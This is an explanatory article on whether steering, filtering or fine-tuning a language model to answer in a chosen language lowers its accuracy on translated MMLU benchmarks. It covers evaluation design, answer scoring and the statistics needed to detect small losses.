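# Does controlling a language model's output language cost accuracy on multilingual benchmarks such as MMLU?

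## What is a language-control intervention, and why test it on MMLU?

Large language models can write in dozens of languages, but they sometimes answer in a language other than the one the user requested or implied, or switch languages partway through. Researchers call this failure language confusion. A language-control intervention is any change meant to control which language a model writes in. The change can be to the model itself, its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes), its decoding (the step that picks each next piece of text) or its prompt. Several such interventions control the output language well, but it is much harder to measure whether they leave the model's knowledge and reasoning intact.

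Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*. A user writing in French asks Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, why a helium balloon rises, and tells it to answer in German. German is therefore the target language, the one the answer should be in. The model sensibly explains that helium is lighter than air, but it does so in French, so a reader who knows only German can't understand the reply. Sterz and colleagues add that this kind of confusion is more common in languages with little training data, so it most affects the people these models already serve worst.

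Developers also have a reason to stop models from replying in the wrong language, because those replies get in the way of evaluation. A company that wants to know how good its model's Turkish is can't find out from replies in English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) notes that such replies leave no valid output in the intended language to evaluate.

The standard tool for measuring whether models reply in the right language is the Language Confusion Benchmark, introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). It covers 15 languages, with 2,600 prompts that expect a reply in the prompt's own language and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. A language detector called fastText checks the replies line by line. Llama 3 70B gave no fully Korean replies to Korean prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B replied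 fully in Korean 100% of the time. When an English prompt asked for a Korean reply, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded only 51.5% of the time.

Language confusion is often smaller and more erratic in newer models. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect line-level results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, show the same model inserting Ukrainian words into a reply to a Korean prompt. In a May 2026 bug report, *Agent responds in Japanese when I ask questions in Chinese*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that began in Chinese and suddenly switched to Japanese, though there was no Japanese anywhere in the project. Reports like this one show that the problem still occurs, but not how often.

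Someone has to choose the target language for an intervention, and the right choice is sometimes open to dispute. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova) tested five leading models on conversations in which the user changes language midway. When the user switched from another language back to English, GPT-5 replied in English more than 95% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 less than 8%, apparently because it kept to the language of the conversation so far.

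### The four families

Activation steering changes a language model's activations while it runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent every token (a word or fragment of a word). Sterz and colleagues average these numbers over many sentences in one language, then subtract the average over all languages, on the theory that what the languages have in common is content. The result is a language vector, a direction in the activations that represents a language such as German. They multiply this vector by a factor called the steering strength and add it to the activations. When the prompt is in French and the answer should be in German, they steer towards German and away from French at the same time.

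Token suppression acts at the last step, after the model has assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary and before it writes the next one. A filter can lower the probability of tokens in the wrong language or remove them entirely. The Language Confusion Gate (2025) does this during decoding. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) instead raises the probability of tokens in the wanted language.

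Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that persist from one conversation to the next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example answers in the right language. Preference optimisation, commonly done with DPO or ORPO, uses pairs of answers, such as one entirely in Korean to prefer and one in mixed languages to reject. Choo and colleagues argue that training on whole answers is too imprecise, and their method adjusts the model only at the first token where a reply slips into another language.

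The last family of interventions controls the language in which a model reasons. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before giving their final answer. This text, called a thinking trace, may be in English even when the question and answer are in Thai. A developer can ask for Thai in the prompt, supply the trace's opening words in Thai, or reward Thai traces during training. These interventions differ a little from the others because they control the text in which the model works out its answer, not just the text that presents it.

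### MMLU and its translations

The Language Confusion Benchmark tests whether a model replies in the right language, not whether the reply is true. It has no answer key, and Marchisio and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, mathematics and anything answerable in a word or phrase because language detectors do badly on short or unusual text. A model could get full marks by replying with fluent nonsense in the right language. Measuring how an intervention affects the model's knowledge therefore requires a second test with right answers, usually MMLU.

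MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, with 14,042 test questions and four options for each. Its authors wrote it in English in 2020, and others have since translated it. An invented question in its style, with the German version beside it:

| English | German |
|---|---|
| A patient lacks vitamin K. Which process does this impair most directly? | Einem Patienten fehlt Vitamin K. Welchen Vorgang beeinträchtigt das am unmittelbarsten? |
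| (A) Blood clotting | (A) Blutgerinnung |
| (B) Night vision | (B) Nachtsehen |
| (C) Collagen formation | (C) Kollagenbildung |
| (D) Calcium absorption | (D) Kalziumaufnahme |

The answer is A in both columns. MMLU is useful here because a researcher can ask the same question in many languages, with the intervention on and off, and mark every reply against one key without judging the prose. The drawback is that the letter A is not specific to any language, so a model that outputs only the letter has hardly been made to write German.

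Three translated versions matter most. They differ in coverage and in how much human work went into them.

| Benchmark | Languages | Questions per language | Manner of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14, besides the English original | 14,042 | Professional human translators, commissioned by OpenAI |
| Global MMLU | 42, English included | About 14,000 | A mixture of machine translation, professional translation and corrections by volunteers |
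| MMLU-ProX | 29, English included | 11,829, or 658 in the Lite version | Machine translation by language models, with expert review |

MMMLU includes Swahili and Yoruba as well as widely spoken European and Asian languages. Global MMLU covers more languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, and overlaps with MMMLU because it reuses MMMLU's professional translations. MMLU-ProX is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English test with up to ten options per question, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other two. All three are translated from English-language tests, so they contain translation errors and culture-specific questions.

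Leading models now do very well on these benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages, against 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, all with extended reasoning before the answer. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, ranks Claude Mythos Preview first of 45 models on MMMLU, at 92.7%. Scores vary more among open models of the size that researchers usually modify. Google DeepMind reports 88.4% on MMMLU for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 67.4% for E2B, the smallest of the family. The available figures for MMLU-ProX are older. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, lists the open model gpt-oss-20b at 77.4% in English and 73.9% in Korean in October 2025.

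These scores are from models that were not steered or filtered. Most published experiments with language control use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, many of them a generation or two old, so we can't predict from a high average for Claude Fable 5.1 how a language vector will affect Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why accuracy might suffer, and why it might not

The main reason to expect damage is that, as Sterz and colleagues note, a model's activations mix the meaning of a text with its language, script and style, and the model produces every token from that mixture. A vector intended to encode only German may therefore encode other things too. The vector also has to be strong enough to change the language while disturbing the activations as little as possible, and those two aims conflict. In another example from Sterz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 is asked in German to name the star closest to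 Earth and to answer in French. Without steering, it replies in German that the star is Proxima Centauri. With steering, it replies in French that it is the Sun. The Sun is the better answer, but steering was meant to change only the language.

Fine-tuning faces the same mixing, because it changes weights that all the languages share. Choo and colleagues warn that SFT can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and that preference optimisation can penalise good content along with the wrong language. If the rejected answer was right about vitamin K but contained two Russian words, training makes the whole answer less likely. They also worry about treating every English word as an error, because models often use an English term to stay precise, and a ban may force a vaguer substitute. That worry applies at least as much to token suppression.

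Models may also use English internally when they write in other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined four open models with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the intermediate layers yielded "water", "lake" and "sun" before the final layers yielded the French nouns. Small grammatical words such as "le" and "du" were not preceded by English equivalents. Schut and colleagues then had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, where shared spellings cannot inflate the count, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B and 55% in Llama 3.1 70B. The share was lower,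 at 41%, in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

The logit lens alone cannot establish that the models think in English, because it shows only words from the vocabulary. An abstract concept that is merely nearer to "water" than to "eau" would look the same as an English word. Schut and colleagues also found that vectors that push a model towards a topic, such as animals, worked better when they came from English text, even when the output was in another language. This supports the view that the models think in English, but earlier work on single-word outputs favoured a language-neutral space, and the question is probably not settled. The answer may not matter for language control, since on either account the model works out much of what it will say in a form that is not yet the target language, and converts it late. An intervention that forces the target language too early, or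 forces the thinking trace out of English, could plausibly interfere with this process.

But the same paper contains the best reason to think that damage is avoidable. Suppose the activations for a fact are roughly a sum of two parts, the fact and the language:

h("capital of Canada") ≈ h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h("hoofdstad van Canada") ≈ h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

If so, blending the two should change the language of the answer, but the answer should still be Ottawa. Schut and colleagues tried such blends on questions about capital cities. Accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages and did not collapse at intermediate blends. They also found that the models store these facts in similar layers whichever language the question is in. But capital cities are among the simplest facts to recall, and an intervention has many more chances to cause an error in a four-step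 physics problem.

Kim and colleagues offer some indirect support from larger models. In their conversations with changing languages, task accuracy held steady whichever language the model replied in. They did not force the reply language, so the result shows only that a capable model can answer equally well in several languages, which is a necessary condition for harmless language control.

### Three scores for ten questions

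Distinguishing the two possibilities requires three metrics. The pass rate is the share of the output in the target language, counted in lines, words or whole responses. Task accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly in any language. Joint accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly in the target language.

Suppose we ask a model ten questions in German, first without an intervention and then with one, and it should reply in German each time. The figures are invented.

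| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in German | 5 | 7 |
| Correct, in English | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong, in German | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong, in English | 1 | 0 |
| **Pass rate (whole responses)** | 60% | 100% |
| **Task accuracy** | 80% | 70% |
| **Joint accuracy** | 50% | 70% |

The intervention has eliminated the language confusion, and a German-speaking user now gets seven usable answers instead of five. But the model also answers one fewer question correctly. A paper that reported only the pass rate and joint accuracy would show two large gains but not this loss.

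The unit that a pass rate counts can also be misleading. A 200-word Korean reply with two Ukrainian words scores 99% by the word count that Choo and colleagues use, but fails if the whole response is the unit. Marchisio and colleagues' line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. Sterz and colleagues describe it as a share of lines, which would be more lenient. The word-level rate in the original benchmark leaves out any response that has already failed on a line, so a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in clean Arabic has a line-level rate of 1% and a word-level rate of 100%.

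Sterz and colleagues measure accuracy on MultiQ, a set of open questions in many languages, by counting an answer as correct only if it is both factually correct and in the expected language. This joint accuracy can rise under steering even if fewer of the model's answers are factually correct.

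## What must a test measure to show whether accuracy was lost?

A language-control intervention reduces accuracy if the model answers fewer questions correctly with it than without it, regardless of the language of the answers. Testing this requires running the same model twice, with and without the intervention, and most of the work is keeping everything else the same.

### The protocol, step by step

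A test should give the model the same questions with and without language control, and keep every reply. The questions must match because some are much harder than others and a few are faulty. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated from English into ten languages. In one German problem, a discount on every second glass had become a discount on every additional glass. An error like that lowers the German score in both runs, so it shouldn't create a difference between them. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a loss from chance variation.

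The decoding settings must match too. Models often pick each token partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same question. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, added language vectors to models answering questions about local culture. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so that any change in an answer came from the vector. The length limit also matters, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. If an intervention switches replies from English to Thai, a tight limit could cut off answers that would have been correct.

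Researchers should also choose the steering strength and layer on data separate from the test questions. If they try many settings on the test questions and report only the best one, the intervention will seem to harm accuracy less than it does. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) avoids this by using three non-overlapping sets of text to build, tune and test the steering vector. In translated benchmarks, tuning on the German version of a question and testing on the Thai version would still reuse the same question. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) therefore keeps all translations of a question in the same set.

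The choice of setting can matter a lot. Al Ghussin and colleagues used development questions to pick layer 26 of Qwen2.5 72B for steering. On the test questions, steering worked best at layer 2 or 3 for multiple choice and at layer 7 or 8 for short answers, depending on the prompt. The tuning goal also matters. Kirtane and Huang tuned for accuracy and left steering off in any language where no setting had helped on the tuning data, so their Japanese score on MGSM is 55.95% both with and without the method. This is sensible when looking for gains, but it would hide a loss. A test for lost accuracy should use whatever setting controls the language well enough to be worth deploying.

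The comparison also needs a baseline that controls the language only through an instruction in the prompt. If that works, there is no reason to accept a loss of accuracy from a stronger method. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests models on 70 open questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines the share of whole responses in the target language with a rating of their relevance. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with averaged language vectors scored 84.5 out of 100, and an instruction in English scored 67.7. On Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for multilingual use, the instruction scored 90.2 and steering scored 83.1.

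A steering test should also include a run with a random vector of the same length as the language vector, because any change to the activations may disturb the model. If the random vector lowers accuracy as much as the German vector does, the loss isn't specific to German. On MGSM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.0% without steering, 62.4% with random vectors and 65.9% with vectors for the right languages, so Kirtane and Huang could attribute most of their gain to the language. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that random vectors had almost no effect once they had averaged four of them, while language vectors had more varied effects, including some clear losses. Adding the language vector at a randomly chosen layer similarly tests whether the choice of layer matters. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning would be to train on the same amount of text without correcting the language.

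The test should include English, even though few people need help getting a model to respond in it. Accuracy is usually highest in English, so there is more to lose, and getting a model to respond in English can also be difficult. In *CLaS-Bench*, only 3.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were in English when it was told to respond in English. Nearly the same share of the questions, one in 32, were already in English, so the instruction seems to have had almost no effect. Researchers should also publish the result for every language, because an intervention can help in one and do harm in another.

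### Letters, probabilities and written answers

Researchers score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU in three main ways.

| Format | What the model writes | What the scorer reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only | One option letter | That letter | Almost no text in the target language |
| Option probabilities | Nothing | The probability of each letter as the next token | May differ from the answer the model would write |
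| Generated answer | Reasoning or a full answer | A letter, number or phrase found in the text | The scorer may misread the reply |

A letter-only test can miss damage because the model writes almost nothing in the target language. For example, the multiple-choice prompt from Al Ghussin and colleagues tells the model to respond strictly in the local language and choose A, B, C or D, but the model can generate only one token. A vector that would turn a Thai paragraph into nonsense may still leave B as the most probable token, in which case the score won't change. So while a fall in a letter-only score is good evidence of damage, a steady score, such as the one Sterz and colleagues report for their steering vectors, is much weaker evidence that no damage occurred.

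Scoring by option probabilities has the same weakness, and the most probable first token can also differ from the answer the model would write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the answer is C. *My Answer is C* (2024) found such mismatches in instruction-tuned models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) later compared the two kinds of scoring on MMLU. Llama 2 7B got 34.9% by first-token probability and 43.1% by its written answers, and Gemma 7B got 30.2% and 50.8%. For Mistral 7B the difference was only 0.4 points. These models are old, but the problem is especially relevant to language control because an intervention that makes replies open with a German word instead of an English one may shift the probabilities of A,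 B, C and D without changing the model's knowledge.

Steering can also act on the option letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed which letter stood for which meaning. Under all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed the model more strongly towards the intended meaning's original letter than towards the meaning itself, and under two of them they pushed it away from that meaning. Language vectors usually come from ordinary sentences with no option letters, so they are probably less prone to this problem, but shuffling the options is an easy way to check.

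A test that has the model generate its answers can reveal damage from steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steered models for traits such as refusal and hallucination, not for language, and compared two-option questions with free writing. In 12 of 288 matched sets of free replies, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. The study removed those sets before scoring, which made sense for its purpose, but a test for lost accuracy should count an unfinished reply as wrong, since the user never gets an answer.

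Scores from different answer formats aren't comparable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that multiple-choice accuracy exceeded free-response accuracy by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 in Arabic, the gap was 32 points. A researcher who compared a letter-only baseline with a generated-answer score would find a large apparent loss caused by the change in format, not by the intervention.

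### The four-cell table

When a model writes out its answers, each one is either correct or wrong, and in the target language or not. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions in Korean and wants answers in Korean.

| | Without: in Korean | Without: other language | With: in Korean | With: other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 420 | 280 | 640 | 10 |
| Wrong | 130 | 170 | 330 | 20 |

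As in the earlier example with ten questions, joint accuracy rises (from 42% to 64%) while task accuracy falls (from 70% to 65%). A simple identity explains how both can happen at once:

joint accuracy = task accuracy − share of answers that are correct but in another language

The intervention lowered task accuracy by 5 points, but it also cut the share of answers that were correct and in the wrong language by 27 points, from 28% to 1%. Joint accuracy therefore rose by 22 points. If a model initially gives many correct answers in the wrong language, an intervention can badly damage its knowledge and still raise joint accuracy.

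Comparing only the answers in Korean misleads in the other direction, because the intervention changes which questions are counted. Of those answers, 76% were correct without the intervention (420 of 550) and 66% with it (640 of 970), which looks like a loss of 10 points. But the model may have answered in Korean mostly when the question was easy, and the intervention then added the harder questions.

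*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) names the two mixed cells. A correct answer in the wrong language is a "language consistency bottleneck", and a wrong answer in the right language is a "multilingual transfer bottleneck" if the model could probably have solved the task in another language. That condition is a reason to keep the replies from both runs, since a wrong Korean answer may result from the intervention or from knowledge the model never had. Accuracy can also rise while fewer answers are in the target language, as happened when Qwen-3-32B was given English instructions on MMLU.

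The per-language scores in *CLaS-Bench* include a real case similar to the invented one. When the target was Korean, Llama 3.1 8B gave 27.7% of its responses in Korean with an English instruction and 99.5% with steering. The combined score rose from 42.7 to 89.8, so someone who read only that score would not know that the relevance of the responses fell from 93.2 to 81.8. However, relevance is not the same as accuracy, and another language model rated it.

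Papers can report both language and correctness in little space. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports the share of sentences in the right language beside each MMMLU accuracy, and *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists correct answers in the wrong language separately. Papers should also say which accuracy they mean. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts a correct MMMLU answer even if the reply is in English, so its scores are task accuracy. A reader who skipped the appendix might mistake them for joint accuracy, which also requires the right language.

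### How much the response language matters

Even an instruction to answer in Chinese, the mildest form of language control, seems to make tasks harder. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the languages of the instruction, the content and the response, which most tests mix together. For instance, a Spanish-speaking employee might ask in Spanish for a Chinese summary of an English email.

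With English, Spanish and Chinese in each role, there are 27 combinations. Zhan and colleagues wrote 90 basic items and produced each one in all 27, which makes 2,430 items per model, and they tested 20 models. Some items ask what a sarcastic writer really thinks. Others ask for the final deadline in a notice that changes it several times, or for a description of a change of plan written purely in the response language. A reply succeeds only if it has the right meaning, is in the right language and obeys the format rules. These are the average success rates for each language in each role:

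| Language | As instruction | As content | As response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.744 | 0.729 | 0.819 |
| Spanish | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Chinese | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.706 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.113 |

The response language matters about four times as much as the content language and six times as much as the instruction language. Part of that effect is language confusion, which lowers the joint score by definition. But the share of replies with the right meaning, scored separately, also fell, from 94.2% for English responses to 88.5% for Spanish and 85.1% for Chinese. The models were less reliable at understanding the same items, or at least at expressing that understanding, when they had to answer in Chinese.

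The effect was smallest where the models had least to write. Success on the deadline items varied by only 0.052 across response languages, compared with 0.163 for the sarcasm items and 0.180 for the changes of plan. Many of the deadline answers are times, numbers or names, and 12 of the 30 are written identically in all three languages. This is the best evidence here that a letter-only test would miss a loss of accuracy from language control, since a letter is even shorter and depends even less on the language.

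In MTM-Bench, a language model judged the meaning of two of the three kinds of item, though the response language still mattered most when Zhan and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different judge. No native Spanish speaker checked the Spanish. The language rule was so strict that "Room 327" in a Chinese reply counted as a failure. When Zhan and colleagues relaxed the rule for a subset of replies, success rose from 55.0% to 63.7% in Spanish but only from 52.5% to 52.7% in Chinese. MTM-Bench covers only three languages and tests control by prompt alone, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost when a vector or a filter controls the language.

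### Correct answers that count as errors

With written answers, a scorer must also recognise a correct answer in any language. The simplest method, exact match, compares the reply with a list of accepted answers. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) showed in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* that this method can fail badly. They gave five open models English trivia questions, each preceded by an irrelevant sentence in another language containing an instruction to ignore it. After a Hindi sentence, Llama 3.1 8B used Devanagari, the Hindi script, in 58% of its replies.

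The model's error rate, scored by exact match, rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. The researchers then read the replies in Devanagari. In 148 of them, the model had answered the same question correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of these replies were still correct. For example, exact match rejected "Colombia" written in Devanagari because that spelling wasn't on the list of accepted answers. Counting those 120 replies as correct lowered the error rate to 47.0%, so most of the apparent rise came from the scoring, but a real rise of 5.4 points remained.

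This bias can make a language-control intervention look better or worse than it is. If a vector pushed Llama back into English, its exact-match score could rise by up to 24 points (120 of 500 answers), even though the model could already answer those questions correctly. If a vector pushed a model from English into Hindi and the list held only English answers, its exact-match score would collapse even if the Hindi answers were right. A test can avoid this bias by listing accepted answers in every language the model might use, or by having someone judge the meaning of each answer regardless of language.

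Scoring by option probabilities removes this bias, but the model then no longer writes an answer. On a multiple-choice test scored that way, the same Llama model showed no significant loss in any condition. Phi-3-mini's score rose from 65.2% to 77.0% after the irrelevant Hindi sentence. Marwah and colleagues attribute the rise to a chance shift in the probabilities of the answer letters, and a real gain in knowledge does seem unlikely.

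Even when the answer is a number or a letter, software has to extract it from the reply, and the usual patterns work better in some scripts than others. Peter and colleagues began with a widely used scorer for MGSM that removes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros after it, so a French reply of "2.000", meaning two thousand, becomes 2. A better extractor alone raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%. In Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B often wrote Bengali digits, it raised the score from 45.2% to 86.4%. A steering vector that moved Gemma's replies from English into Bengali could therefore lower its measured score by changing the digits it wrote, even if its arithmetic stayed the same.

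Several projects have found ways to reduce these errors. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) converts the wide punctuation used in some scripts to ordinary punctuation and searches for the translated names of the options. For MMLU-ProX-Lite, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) looks for each language's closing phrase, such as "the answer is", and asks another model to find the answer if the phrase is missing. This fallback matters for language control because a reply in the wrong language won't contain the expected phrase.

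When no answer can be extracted from a response, the scorer needs a fallback rule. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts the response as wrong because following the format is part of the task. *ABCD* (2026) picks an answer at random, and reports that the standard MMLU-Pro code, as a last resort, accepts a stray letter from A to J. "A" and "I" are also English words, so that rule probably behaves differently in English than in Thai. Any of these rules can create a false difference in accuracy if the intervention changes how often extraction fails.

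Good extractors may make the problem small. *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual test of reasoning and culture, found near-zero extraction errors for most models. The highest rate of correct answers marked wrong was 1.27%, for Llama 3.1 8B. *Macaron* reasonably concludes that these errors don't affect its results, but Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models researchers steer most often, and 1.27% is as large as some of the losses they are looking for. The figure also comes from an unmodified model, so anyone testing an intervention should measure the rate again in every language, with and without the intervention.

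## How small a loss can a benchmark detect?

Even if every answer is graded correctly, a benchmark score is uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions someone could ask. A model that scores 55% on one set of questions might score 54% or 56% on another set of equal difficulty. If a steering vector seems to lower accuracy by one point, the drop may be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on that draw and the model's accuracy on the whole supply. For an accuracy p on n questions:

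SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 55% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.42 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.8 points, on each side of the score.

The difference between two separate scores is less certain than either score, because both contain chance errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two scores near 55%, this comes to 0.59 points. Two equally good models could differ by up to about 1.2 points by chance, so a loss of half a point would be very hard to detect.

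### Comparing the same questions

When both versions of the model answer the same questions, researchers can measure the difference much more precisely by comparing the answers one by one. Only answers that change between right and wrong affect it. If b is the share that turn from right to wrong, and c the share that turn from wrong to right, then:

accuracy lost = b − c

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

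Suppose an intervention changes 3% of MMLU answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right. The measured loss is zero, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points. If the two conditions were tested on separate sets of questions, the interval would be about ±1.2 points, and narrowing it to ±0.4 would take about eight times as many questions. With only 400 questions, the same in both conditions, these rates of change give an interval of about ±2.4 points.

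McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same idea to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. A harmless intervention should turn about as many answers right as wrong, just as a fair coin lands heads about as often as tails. Suppose that 451 of the 14,042 answers turn wrong and 391 turn right, a net loss of 60 answers or 0.43 points. The test statistic is:

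(451 − 391)² / (451 + 391) = 4.28

Chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this loss is statistically significant.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact, one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses. In this example, it gives the probability of getting at least 451 heads in 842 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2%. They developed the method for models modified to run faster, often by quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely). With about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B.

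Some answers change even when the model is unmodified. Kübler and colleagues re-ran Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, with different software and on different hardware. From 1.3% to 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong, with no significant loss of accuracy. Rounding errors can change an answer even under greedy decoding, so not every changed answer in a steering experiment is caused by the steering vector. Running the unmodified model twice shows how many answers change through noise alone.

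Miller advises against lowering the randomness of a model's output just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. The alternative is to collect several answers per question. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half.

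### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test can fail to find a loss because there is none or because the test has too few questions. The table gives four invented results. The last column shows whether the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than one point.

| Questions | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change in accuracy (95% interval), points | Significant loss? | Loss over 1 point excluded? |
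|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 12 | 0.0 (−2.4 to +2.4) | No | No |
| 400 | 16 | 8 | −2.0 (−4.4 to +0.4) | No | No |
| 14,042 | 421 | 421 | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.4) | No | Yes |
| 14,042 | 451 | 391 | −0.43 (−0.83 to −0.02) | Yes | Yes |

A paper could truthfully report "no significant difference" for the first three results, but only the third is good evidence that the intervention preserved accuracy. In the second, the model lost two points and the test was too small to confirm the loss. In the fourth, the loss is probably real but small enough that many developers would accept it.

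The last column is a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the modified model is at most slightly worse than the original. *Beyond Point Estimates* recommends this question when a new model has practical advantages that its accuracy score doesn't capture, and writing in the user's language is such an advantage. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the largest loss that would be tolerable, called the margin.
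2. Calculate the 95% interval for the change in accuracy.
3. Claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

The equivalence margin should depend on how much a loss would matter to the user. A one-point loss might be acceptable in a tutor that explains chemistry in Thai. A wide margin makes the test easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzle-solving in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages and still counted as equivalent. That margin matched the benchmark's difficulty bands, but a test that used it would miss most of the losses at issue in language control.

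The margin and the share of changed answers together determine how many questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of passing when there is really no loss, the approximate formula is:

n = 7.85 × (b + c) / margin²

| Share of answers that change | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | 0.5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, similar to repeated runs | 400 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 6%, as in the examples above | 1,200 | 4,700 | 18,800 |
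| 14%, typical of compressed models on MMLU | 2,700 | 11,000 | 44,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The full MMLU has enough questions to exclude a one-point loss in any of these rows, but excluding a half-point loss is realistic only if the intervention changes few answers.

The 14% figure comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026). Singh calculates that testing a compressed model on MMLU with a two-point margin takes 2,164 questions, partly because the calculation uses a 90% interval. The questions are also meant to show that accuracy neither fell nor rose by more than the margin, which requires two statistical tests. Each has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is about 60%, so 2,164 questions are probably too few to show both.

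Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged, and found none with a margin stated in advance. When there is no such margin, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests reporting the smallest one the data would support. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size would matter to them.

### Answer flips

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of how much compression alters a model. They count the share of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not those that change from one wrong option to another. On MMLU, one method that stores numbers in 4 bits flipped 8–16% of answers. Yet for most of the methods, models and tasks they tested, accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

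Dutta and colleagues attribute the near match between gains and losses to the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, which makes them easier for a small disturbance to change. When Llama 2 70B answered an MMLU question correctly, its preferred option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The higher rate among wrong answers helps offset the fact that some of them change to another wrong option, while every changed right answer becomes a loss.

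If the model began with 55% accuracy and 5.0% of its right answers became wrong, it would lose 2.8 percentage points of accuracy from those answers. Another 5.9% of all answers would start wrong and change. If a third of those changed to the right option, the model would regain 2.0 points. The share is usually above a third because the right option is often the model's second choice, so the gains come close to the losses.

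Many answers can flip between right and wrong even when the score stays the same. Singh compared compressed models with their originals across 1,707 model-task pairs. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

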